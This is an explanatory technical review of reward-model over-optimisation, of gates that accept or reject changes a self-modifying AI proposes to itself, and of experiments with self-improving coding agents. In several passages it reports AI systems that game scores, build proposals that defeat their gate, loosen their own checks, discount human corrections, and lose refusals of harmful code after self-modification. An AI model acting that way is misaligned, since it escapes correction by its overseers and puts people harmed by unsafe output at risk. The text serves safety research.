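Here *a* is the initial rate of improvement and *b* determines how fast over-optimisation cancels it. The peak is at *d* = *a*/2*b*, where the quality is *a*²/4*b*. With illustrative values of *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.05, the peak is at *d* = 6, with a quality of 1.8. Anyone who extended the early gains in a straight line would have expected 3.6, exactly twice as much. The table compares this with a worse reward model, for which *b* is 0.15:

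| Distance *d* | Number of responses *n* | Quality if *b* = 0.05 | Quality if *b* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| 6 | about 10^16 | 1.80 | −1.80 |

With the worse reward model, quality peaks at about 150 responses, and selecting from 24 million is no better than picking one at random. Nobody could generate enough responses to reach the peak with the better reward model.

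The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula's two constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could also predict the height of the peak for different sizes.

### Finding the peak without the true score

The proxy score rises both before and after the true score peaks, so developers can't use it to locate the peak. Estimating *a* and *b* requires the true score, which in practice means asking people. If people prefer one checkpoint to another 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500 comparisons for the two-point margin over 50% to be twice the standard error. Neighbouring checkpoints differ very little near the peak, so developers would need even more comparisons there.

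Because the curve is flat near its peak, stopping slightly too early or too late lowers quality only a little. With *b* = 0.05, stopping at *d* = 5 gives a quality of 1.75 instead of 1.8. A developer who is unsure should therefore stop somewhat early, since the formula is also more reliable at distances that people have already checked.

Reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Gao and colleagues found that it follows a different curve:

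quality = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

This peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), so a small error in the constants can move the peak a long way. If *a* is 0.6, changing *b* from 0.2 to 0.22 moves the peak from 7.4 to 5.6. Reinforcement learning also covered much more distance than best-of-*n* selection for the same improvement, so a developer cannot assume that a distance that is safe for one method is safe for the other.

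Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve quality at a given distance from that model, so it worked much like stopping early. The developer still had to choose its strength. According to the researchers' calculations, collecting fresh human comparisons during training and using them to update the reward model should help more, because this corrects errors on the kinds of response the model has started to produce.

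*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and that the curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. They concluded that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

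√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds roughly ln *M*, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks making the model worse. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. If the improvement followed this formula exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

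They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The relationship with *M* fitted the results closely, even when random noise had reversed about a third of the preferences. A developer can use it to plan how far to extend training after collecting more data. But the researchers used the gold score to locate each peak, so a developer still needs human judgements to find the first peak.

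Even a gold score can be wrong. On the riddle about holes, the highest gold score among the published examples, 0.55, went to an answer about a pothole rather than to the correct answer, a sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't account for the gap between gold scores and what people want. They also warn that their formulas may fail for a model that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

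Choosing the final checkpoint by its test score can add a little over-optimisation. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each test score has an independent random error of about 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be nearly 4 points too high. Developers who choose the highest-scoring checkpoint should test it again on questions not used to choose it, and use the second score in any forecast or safety assessment.

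## Deciding whether to accept a change that a system proposes to itself

A self-modifying system can keep proposing changes to itself for as long as it runs, whereas a trained network stops changing when its developers stop training it. An agent might suggest a patch to its own code, a rewritten prompt, a new tool or a newly fine-tuned set of parameters. A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects each proposal. The gates developers use include test suites, reward models and language models that review code, and sometimes a person decides.

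A gate is sound if it accepts only changes that improve the system, and complete if it accepts every such change. It is easy to make a gate sound by refusing every change, or complete by accepting every change, but developers want both properties. A forecaster also needs to know how often the gate accepts a change that does not improve the system and how often it refuses one that would, because these errors determine which versions of the system can come next.

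### A proposal that defeats its gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for every possible proposal. They treat each version of a system as a computer program p and give it a score, J(p). The score is 1 if p stops and outputs 1 on input 0. Otherwise it is 0, even if p runs forever. A proposed program q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). The gate V examines both programs, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it.

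Suppose that V is both sound and complete, and that the current program p outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Now consider a proposal q that does the following on the input 0:

1. It runs V(p, q), which is the gate's decision on whether to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

This program has to refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that such a program exists. Because the gate always finishes, q does too.

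If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. That is no higher than J(p), so the gate is not sound, because it has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1, so the gate is not complete, because it has rejected a real improvement. Every gate must either accept or reject a change, and the same recipe produces a q for any gate, so no gate is both sound and complete. Replacing V with a more careful gate therefore doesn't help.

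Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, which makes precise the earlier point that no single procedure can predict the behaviour of every program. The theorem applies to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, such as scoring higher than p. But it shows only that a perfect gate doesn't exist, whereas the newer proof also constructs a proposal on which a given gate fails. The proposal uses the gate's decision to make that decision wrong, so it is an extreme case of reward hacking.

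The proof works for the simple score and for any other score that depends only on a program's behaviour and can take at least two different values. The researchers also wrote their main proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so doubts about the result are better directed at whether the set-up resembles real systems.

Instead of requiring a verdict on every proposal, a developer could require the gate only to pick one improvement from the proposals a program generates, whenever there is one. This is also impossible to guarantee, even if the gate can read the generator's code. The generator can first list a program q that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, then fill the rest of the list with copies of p. Picking q is therefore a mistake, but if the gate doesn't pick q, it misses the only improvement on the list.

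### What the theorem leaves open

Adding randomness to the gate doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a gate uses random numbers and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time for every pair of programs. Another program could run the gate with all the possible random numbers and return its most frequent answer. That program would be a perfect gate with no randomness, which the theorem rules out.

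Keeping the gate's decision rule secret makes the bad proposal harder to find, but the proposal still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, since every acceptance or refusal gives the proposer some evidence about the rule. It is therefore a reasonable defence against a particular proposer, but it can't support a guarantee.

The theorem applies only to gates that are computable procedures, so it doesn't limit a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on judgements from outside the automatic loop. But the theorem doesn't show that people judge well, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a long patch can easily accept a bad change or refuse a good one.

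Restricting the proposals can also help. If an agent may change only ten on/off settings, developers can test all 1,024 possible versions. They can also withhold all information about the gate from the proposer, or give the gate more computing power than the proposer. Nobody has yet worked out in general which restrictions make which guarantees possible.

Finally, developers can give up one of the two guarantees. In safety work they will usually prefer a sound gate that misses some improvements, and they then need to know how many it misses.

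### Guarantees from bounded tests

Real gates use time limits. A developer can run each program for at most *T* steps and give it a bounded score of 1 only if it outputs 1 within that time. If the developer also limits the number of proposals and the time allowed to generate each one, the gate can test them all. Moser and colleagues prove that such a gate picks only proposals with a higher bounded score than the current program's, and that it always finds one if the list contains one.

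The trick behind the impossibility proof no longer works. To use the gate's decision, q has to run the gate, but the gate runs programs for up to *T* steps each, so it takes longer than *T* steps. A q that tries this will run out of time and score 0.

Tests in which an agent interacts with an environment need further restrictions, such as a finite set of actions and a limit on computation per step. If rewards can be arbitrary real numbers, it may be impossible to decide whether two scores are exactly equal. A developer can avoid this problem by accepting a change only if its score is higher by some fixed margin.

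The bounded score is a proxy score, though, and the guarantee doesn't cover how the program would do with more time. A proposal can exploit this without running the gate. Code that recognises the test questions and behaves well only on them has a high bounded score, so even a perfect gate for that score will accept it.

### Proxy drift over several accepted changes

The gap between the proxy score and the true score can widen with each accepted change. Moser and colleagues demonstrate this with a series of programs, which we work through here for six tasks. A program's true score is the number of tasks it eventually solves, and its bounded score is the number it solves within the time limit.

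The original program solves all six tasks but takes too long on each, so its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 6. Each change makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail on another:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
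| After 3 changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that measures the bounded score without error accepts all three changes. Someone who looks only at that score will report steady progress, although the system can now solve only half as many tasks as it could at the start. As in over-optimisation during a training run, the proxy score rises while true quality falls. In this example, that happens without an adversary, self-reference or measurement error.

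The researchers recommend keeping the short time limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-testing with a longer one. In the example, a long enough test after the first change would reveal the loss by giving 5 instead of 6. Developers therefore need to run the long test on the original version too, and to save that version in case they want to go back to it. If they re-test only after every third change, they will not discover the loss until half the ability has gone.

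Re-testing reduces drift but cannot rule it out, because someone could build the same example for the larger budget by making the slow answers even slower. It is also unknown how fast the true score could fall if the system proposing the changes adapted to the re-testing schedule. Developers might therefore vary the schedule and use new tasks for the long tests. The table shows only that drift is possible, and finding out how common it is requires comparing short and long tests on a real series of versions.

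### Gates that demand proof

A gate can avoid bad changes altogether by accepting only those that come with a proof of improvement. The best-known such design is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It starts with one program that solves problems and another that searches for proofs. Its developers also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, what they know of the environment, and a utility function, which defines the total reward the machine should maximise.

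The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now will give higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone would let the search continue, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting for a better replacement. The machine can change its utility function, but only if the change gives higher expected utility under the old one.

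The machine has to ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts this limit. A machine with limited time also misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

Moser and colleagues show that, for the simple score used earlier, a gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list every change the gate will ever accept by working through all possible proofs. But no program can list every real improvement, because confirming that the old program scores 0 may require confirming that it runs forever, and running it for any finite time can't show that. The gate must therefore miss some real improvements. If it missed only finitely many, adding them by hand would complete the list, so it must miss infinitely many.

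Rice's theorem may matter less in practice than it seems. Schmidhuber argues that it concerns infinite sets of cases, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. The machine also only needs to show which of two options is better, not calculate the value of either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the few moments the change takes.

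Writing the axioms is a more serious difficulty for today's AI systems. A proof that a change will raise utility is only as reliable as the description of the environment and the definition of utility it uses. Developers of language models have no formal definition of a helpful or honest answer, and their written specifications leave much to judgement. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is named after the Gödel machine, but it accepts changes based on benchmark results rather than proofs.

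### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proofs faces another problem when it builds a successor that also relies on proofs. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the general aim as an agent that "tiles", meaning that it produces further agents with similar goals. In a purely logical setting, it can trust those agents if it can prove that their conclusions will be true.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Before doing so, it has to show that anything the successor proves safe really is safe. For each statement φ, it therefore needs to prove

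if *T* proves φ, then φ is true

According to Löb's theorem, the agent's formal system *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only if *T* can already prove φ. If *T* could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones. The agent therefore cannot prove that its successor's proofs are reliable in general, even though the successor uses the same axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

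The agent could avoid the obstacle by checking each of the successor's actions separately, but not if the successor is more capable than it is. It then has to trust the successor without knowing exactly what it will do, much as Deep Blue's programmers could not list its moves. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection.

The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, because *T* can prove that some weaker systems are reliable. But each generation would then need weaker axioms than the last, and eventually the axioms would be too weak to be useful.

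Schmidhuber claims that a proof in favour of one change also covers all the later changes that follow from it, because their effects are part of the utility being compared. This is true of any proof the machine finds, but the Löbian obstacle may prevent it from finding one when the later changes will themselves depend on proofs.

One reply is that an agent can act on a high probability that its successor's conclusions are right, without a proof that they all are. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents of this kind. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. The paper sketches basic results of that sort for agents that maximise expected utility, including agents that follow the policy they would have chosen before making any observations.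 These results concern idealised agents, so they offer little direct help to someone forecasting the behaviour of a trained network.

Another reply is to keep the gate fixed. If the system can change everything except the gate, it never has to prove that its own logic is reliable, because its developers have made that judgement. The system then cannot improve the logic it uses to check changes. For present systems this limitation seems well worth accepting, since developers already control the test programs and can keep them on machines that the system cannot alter.

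### How many good changes a statistical gate can accept

The main argument for proofs is that small risks add up. If each accepted change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, a thousand changes carry a total risk of about 0.1%, but a million carry a risk of about 63%. A system that will change itself many times therefore needs an acceptance rule that very rarely allows a bad change, but such a rule may also reject nearly all the good ones.

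Scrivens (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. The paper is a single-author preprint, so other researchers may not have checked its proofs, but anyone can reproduce its main figure from a table of the normal distribution.

The calculation concerns a classifier, a gate that measures some features of each proposed change and accepts it if the result passes a cut-off. Safe and unsafe changes give overlapping results. In the main example, both sets of results follow a bell curve and their averages are one standard deviation apart. If *N* is the number of proposals, *B* the total number of false acceptances allowed, and Δ the separation between the averages, the greatest number of good changes that the gate can accept is

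*N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its average, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. Allowing one false acceptance in a million proposals requires a cut-off 4.75 standard deviations above the average for unsafe changes. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the average for safe changes, so only about 87 in a million safe changes pass.

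| Proposals | Good changes accepted | Share of good changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 18.3 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 0.33% |
| 100,000 | 54.8 | 0.055% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 0.0087% |

The figure of 87 acceptances is calculated as if all million proposals were good, and the limit of one false acceptance as if all million were bad. If half are good and half are bad, the gate can accept about 76 good changes with one expected false acceptance. If only one proposal in a thousand is bad, it can accept about 18,000. The gate's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how often the system proposes bad changes. Developers can estimate this rate from past proposals, but it may change as the system does.

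The separation between the averages matters just as much. Increasing it from one standard deviation to three raises the number of good changes in the original calculation from 87 to about 40,000. But Scrivens reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical control systems. At 0.09, the gate would accept one or two good changes in a million. A developer who wants to use a classifier should therefore look for better features before collecting more data on poor ones.

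The preprint also contains a theorem about systems that go on changing forever. If the false acceptance rate follows a power law that falls fast enough to keep the total risk finite, such as 1/*n*² at step *n*, then the expected number of good changes that a classifier accepts is finite too. The theorem doesn't cover some slower schedules, under which an ideal classifier could in principle accept good changes indefinitely. It also applies only if safe and unsafe changes overlap.

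### The comparison with a verifier

Scrivens compares the classifier's 87 good changes with about 500,000 for a verifier, which accepts only changes that it can show to be safe. The verifier starts from a version that has passed a set of safety checks by a known margin. It also needs an upper limit on the system's sensitivity, meaning how much the measured behaviour can change for a given change in the parameters. It then accepts any change smaller than

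safe distance = safety margin / sensitivity

A change within this distance can't use up the margin, so it can't cause a failure on those checks. The verifier only has to measure the distance and needs no examples of unsafe changes.

The figure of 500,000 assumes that the verifier accepts half of all good changes. In an experiment on GPT-2, a small language model, the verifier accepted 35.2%, which would lower the figure to 352,000. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. This narrow definition doesn't cover whether the model would deceive anyone or help with an attack.

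The experimenters tried 50 random changes within the safe distance, and all of them passed. But 92 of the 100 changes they tried outside it also passed, so the test contained few changes that could have exposed a mistake. The sensitivity was an estimate, based on random changes and multiplied by five for safety. If the true sensitivity is higher than that, the guarantee of no false acceptances no longer holds. Without that guarantee, 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

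Calculating a sensitivity limit from the network's structure avoids this uncertainty but leaves very little room for change. For a network with the dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only about two steps of fine-tuning fitted within the calculated distance. A verifier can allow further change by checking the new version thoroughly and measuring a new safe distance from it. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports doing this 42 times over 200 steps of fine-tuning on such a model, with no violations detected, again using estimated sensitivities. A stricter check with 50 prompts found 20 violations that a simpler check had missed, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the check at each stage.

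The comparison also gives the two gates different information. Safe and unsafe changes overlap everywhere in the classifier's features, while the verifier receives each change's distance from a version that has passed its checks. If the classifier had that distance as a feature, it could pick out the smallest changes, which are all safe, and the impossibility result would no longer apply. Developers can conclude that small steps from a well-tested version are easier to approve than large ones, but the result gives them no general reason to prefer proofs to statistics.

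### Changes that make later learning unreliable

A change can improve a system's present performance but make its later performance harder to predict. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) studied this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, for systems that can change the kinds of model they can learn. They measured the flexibility of a family of models by its capacity, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

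In one of their examples, a system separates points on a line into two classes with a polynomial curve. A curve of degree 3 can produce any labelling of four points, so its success on four points is no evidence that it will work on a fifth. Suppose the system raises the degree by one whenever that improves the fit to its current data. Each change looks sensible, but if nothing limits the degree, the system may eventually fit any data it has without learning anything that applies to new data.

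Wang and colleagues proved that a system that modifies itself keeps a standard guarantee of learning if and only if the combined set of models it could reach has limited capacity. The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the system's error on new data will be close to the lowest its models allow, whatever the source of the data. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because many simple families of models can form a very flexible one when combined.

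They propose a gate with two conditions. A new version has to stay within a family of models whose capacity developers have limited in advance, and it has to reduce the error on held-out data by more than 2ε + τ. The term ε allows for chance and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 20%, the best possible error is 5% and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 15 changes. The allowance for chance is roughly

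ε ≈ √((*K* + ln(1/*q*))/*n*)

where *K* is the capacity limit, *n* the number of held-out examples, and *q* the chance that the guarantee fails. For a capacity of 100, a 5% chance of failure and 10,000 examples, ε is about 10 percentage points, so the gate would refuse any change that improved the score by less than about 20 points. With a million examples, the requirement falls to about 2 points plus τ. Large neural networks have far greater capacity, so for them the formula would refuse almost everything. Networks often do much better on new data than such worst-case formulas suggest, as the researchers acknowledge, but they argue that a system free to keep increasing its capacity should not rely on this.

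The guarantee also requires that the held-out data come from the same source as the data the system will meet in use, and that the system cannot weaken the gate. A system that selects changes for their immediate benefit may select one that loosens the gate, because a looser gate lets more of its changes through. A second gate that protects the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem, and suggest either keeping the gate fixed or enforcing it from outside the system.

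A later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), argues that gates should also test whether people can still correct the system. It describes a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually changes its own learning rule to give corrections less weight. The system still does well on its tasks, so a test of current behaviour would not reveal the change. A gate could detect it by giving the old and new versions the same small set of corrections and comparing how much each version's behaviour changes, including on related questions the corrections did not mention.

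### How far the theorems apply to existing systems

Most existing self-improving systems are far more limited than the programs in these theorems. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) lists language models that revise their own answers, train on data they generated or rewrite their scaffolds, and systems that discover new algorithms. Such systems test a finite number of proposals within a fixed budget. The impossibility of a perfect gate therefore matters little to their developers, since these tests could only ever have shown how a proposal scored within those limits.

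Drift is a more immediate concern because it can happen under these conditions. Small risks also add up as the number of changes grows. The Löbian obstacle would become a practical problem only if developers built systems that had to prove their successors trustworthy, and leading systems don't work that way.

None of the theorems gives the error rate of a particular gate, so developers have to measure it. They can mix changes they know to be good or bad into the system's own proposals and count the gate's mistakes on them. If the gate refuses all of 100 bad changes, developers can be 95% confident only that it accepts fewer than about 3% of bad changes. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need to test about three million bad changes without an error.

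Even a large test of this kind may overstate how well the gate works, because bad changes that people invent may be easier to detect than those the system proposes. Developers should therefore add to the test any bad change that the gate accepted and longer testing later exposed. They should also repeat the test as the system becomes more capable, because a gate that caught an earlier version's bad proposals may miss a later version's.

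## Following a self-modifying agent through many versions

A gate tests one change at a time, but a forecaster also needs to know how the agent will behave after dozens of accepted changes. The most detailed evidence comes from coding agents that rewrite their own code, such as those in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains a single simple one. This agent is a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each iteration has four steps:

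1. The search program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few working children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The language model reads the logs of the parent's test results and suggests one new feature. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
3. The search program tests the child on 10 programming tasks. If the child does well enough, it goes on to a set of 50, and on one benchmark the leading agents attempt 200.
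4. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

The last step is a very lenient gate, because a child can score worse than its parent and still enter the archive. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected both and lost everything that later agents built on them.

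Agents could change only their own code, not the tests, the archive or the rule for picking parents. The language model's parameters also stayed the same, so every gain came from changes to the scaffold.

A run had 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, and took about two weeks on SWE-bench Verified. The second benchmark, Polyglot, contains programming tasks in several languages.

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
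|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The first agent did equally well on the 50 Polyglot tasks and on the full set, but the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks and 30.7% on the full set. The search had picked the best agent from dozens for its score on those 50 tasks, so part of the 38% was probably luck or a fit to those particular tasks. That makes 30.7% the better starting point for a forecast.

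In one comparison run, the first agent wrote all the modifications, so later agents could not use their new skills to improve the next ones. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In another run, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one poor change held back the versions after it. The full system outscored both runs on each benchmark, which suggests that the agents were getting better at improving agents and that the archive helped.

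Many of the useful changes were mundane. One agent's editing tool overwrote whole files, and the agent replaced it with a tool that swaps a single exact piece of text. Many later improvements built on this change. Other agents also tried to make editing more precise but used different code, and Zhang and colleagues report that such differences can greatly affect performance. The description of a suggested feature was therefore not enough to predict how much it would help.

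The gains also depended on the language model. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the first agent, about the same as the original model, but 59.5% in the best agent. Another model, o3-mini, scored 23.0% in the first agent and 33.0% in the best. A developer who tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet only in the first agent's scaffold would have concluded that the new model made no difference. A forecast for an agent therefore has to cover the combination of model and scaffold.

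In a separate run with a different aim, one agent reached a perfect score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure.

### Whether an early version predicts its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that they will have better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

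They borrowed the biological term clade, which means an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the quality that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search:

CMP(*a*) = expected value of the highest *U*(*a′*) among all *a′* in the clade of *a*

Here *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves. Nobody can know this value during the search, so the researchers estimate it by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

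estimate = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose two agents each have two children, and every agent attempts 50 tasks:

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 22 | 20 | 72 of 150 (48%) |
| Agent B | 20 | 31 | 33 | 84 of 150 (56%) |

Selecting parents by the agents' own scores favours A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine selects them by the clade estimate, which favours B. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing weak ones early.

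After the searches finished, the researchers compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. In SICA, a similar system that always modifies the best agent so far, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.27, respectively. An agent's score therefore accounted for between 8% and 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

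The clade estimate did better than an agent's own score, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. To avoid circular reasoning, the researchers left out the agent's own results and the whole branch that contained its best descendant, so the estimate had to predict the best branch from the others. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, they are 0.51 and 0.87, so the clade estimate still did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

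Measurement error must be part of the reason an agent's own score is a weak predictor of its descendants' performance. If an agent solves half of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, enough to hide real differences between parents. The clade estimate benefits from more tests as well as from including descendants, but it can't help with a new agent that has no descendants yet. A developer could have such an agent produce a few children and test them before judging what it will lead to.

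Better predictions reduced the processor time the search needed, but it is less clear that they led to better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50%. Wang and colleagues present this as an improvement, but their method's agent solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

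These runs also show that a forecaster could go badly wrong by extrapolating from an earlier run. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points when it started at 20%, but only 13 when it started at 40% with a different model and a limited number of tests. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine started at 53.2% and gained 8 points. The runs differ in several ways, but they fit the common pattern that improvements get harder to find as the starting score rises. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the agent from the longer run scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its first ancestor.

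### Hyperagents: changing the procedure that makes improvements

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turned test logs into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the system edit this procedure too in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The researchers still fixed the language model, the tasks and the scoring, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing which earlier version to modify.

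The researchers ran each method five times and reported medians. On coding, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. In other runs, hyperagents worked on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from 0% to 71%, though the first agent scored zero only because it did not format its answers as required. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to these tasks reached 59%, which was not significantly lower.

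The researchers then moved the resulting agents to a new job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. To measure how good a meta agent was at making improvements, they stopped it from changing, let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations, and recorded how far the best one exceeded the starting agent. They also moved the two parts separately:

| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Gain in grading accuracy |
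|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| Original | Transferred | 10 points |
| Transferred | Original | 62 points |
| Transferred | Transferred | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the hyperagents had learned something general about how to improve an agent. The transferred programs included routines for tracking scores across versions and a memory for notes on what had worked. According to one note, an over-correction in the previous version had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the new job.

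Testing the transferred hyperagents directly on mathematics grading would have missed this difference, because they scored zero at the start, as the original agent did. Anyone assessing a self-modifying system should therefore measure how well it makes improvements as well as how well it currently performs. Zhang and colleagues chose which hyperagents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved, not by the hyperagents' own scores.

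The transferred hyperagents' advantage may be mostly a head start. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 iterations, the transferred hyperagents reached 64% and the original agent reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

They warn that such systems could change faster than people can audit or interpret them. They ran the agents' code in isolated environments with limits on time and memory, and logged every prompt, tool call, code change and failure. They also hid the final test tasks from the agents, but acknowledge that this does not stop an agent from gaming the scores it is trained on. They expect safeguards like these to become harder to maintain, and perhaps infeasible, as the systems grow more capable.

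They nevertheless suggest letting future hyperagents change how the search selects and evaluates agents, though they accept that keeping these parts fixed is safer. Such changes would also make forecasting harder. If a system can alter its own tests, a rise in its score from 60% to 70% may reflect an easier test, and forecasters can't extend a trend across scores from different tests. Developers who allow such changes should keep a separate set of tests that the system can't reach.

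### Safety behaviour that worsens along the way

The searches described so far selected agents for how well they did their tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens to safety when agents change themselves in this way. It covered changes to an agent's model parameters, memory, tools and workflow, which is the order in which the agent's steps run and combine.

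Two of their experiments compared how often an agent refused to write harmful code before and after it had changed itself to do better at ordinary programming:

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | After adding a cautionary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In the memory experiment, the agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench tasks, which involved ordinary bug fixing, and wrote notes on the strategies that had worked. Its parameters stayed the same. The cautionary instruction was to treat the notes as references, not rules. Developers who repeat the experiment should also test the agent with an equal amount of unrelated text, since any long addition to the prompt might weaken refusals somewhat.

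The new workflow produced three answers to each request and combined them. The combining step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one. This change also looked harmless, and a reviewer checking it for signs of bad intent would have found none.

Training on self-generated tasks had a similar effect. All the models Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

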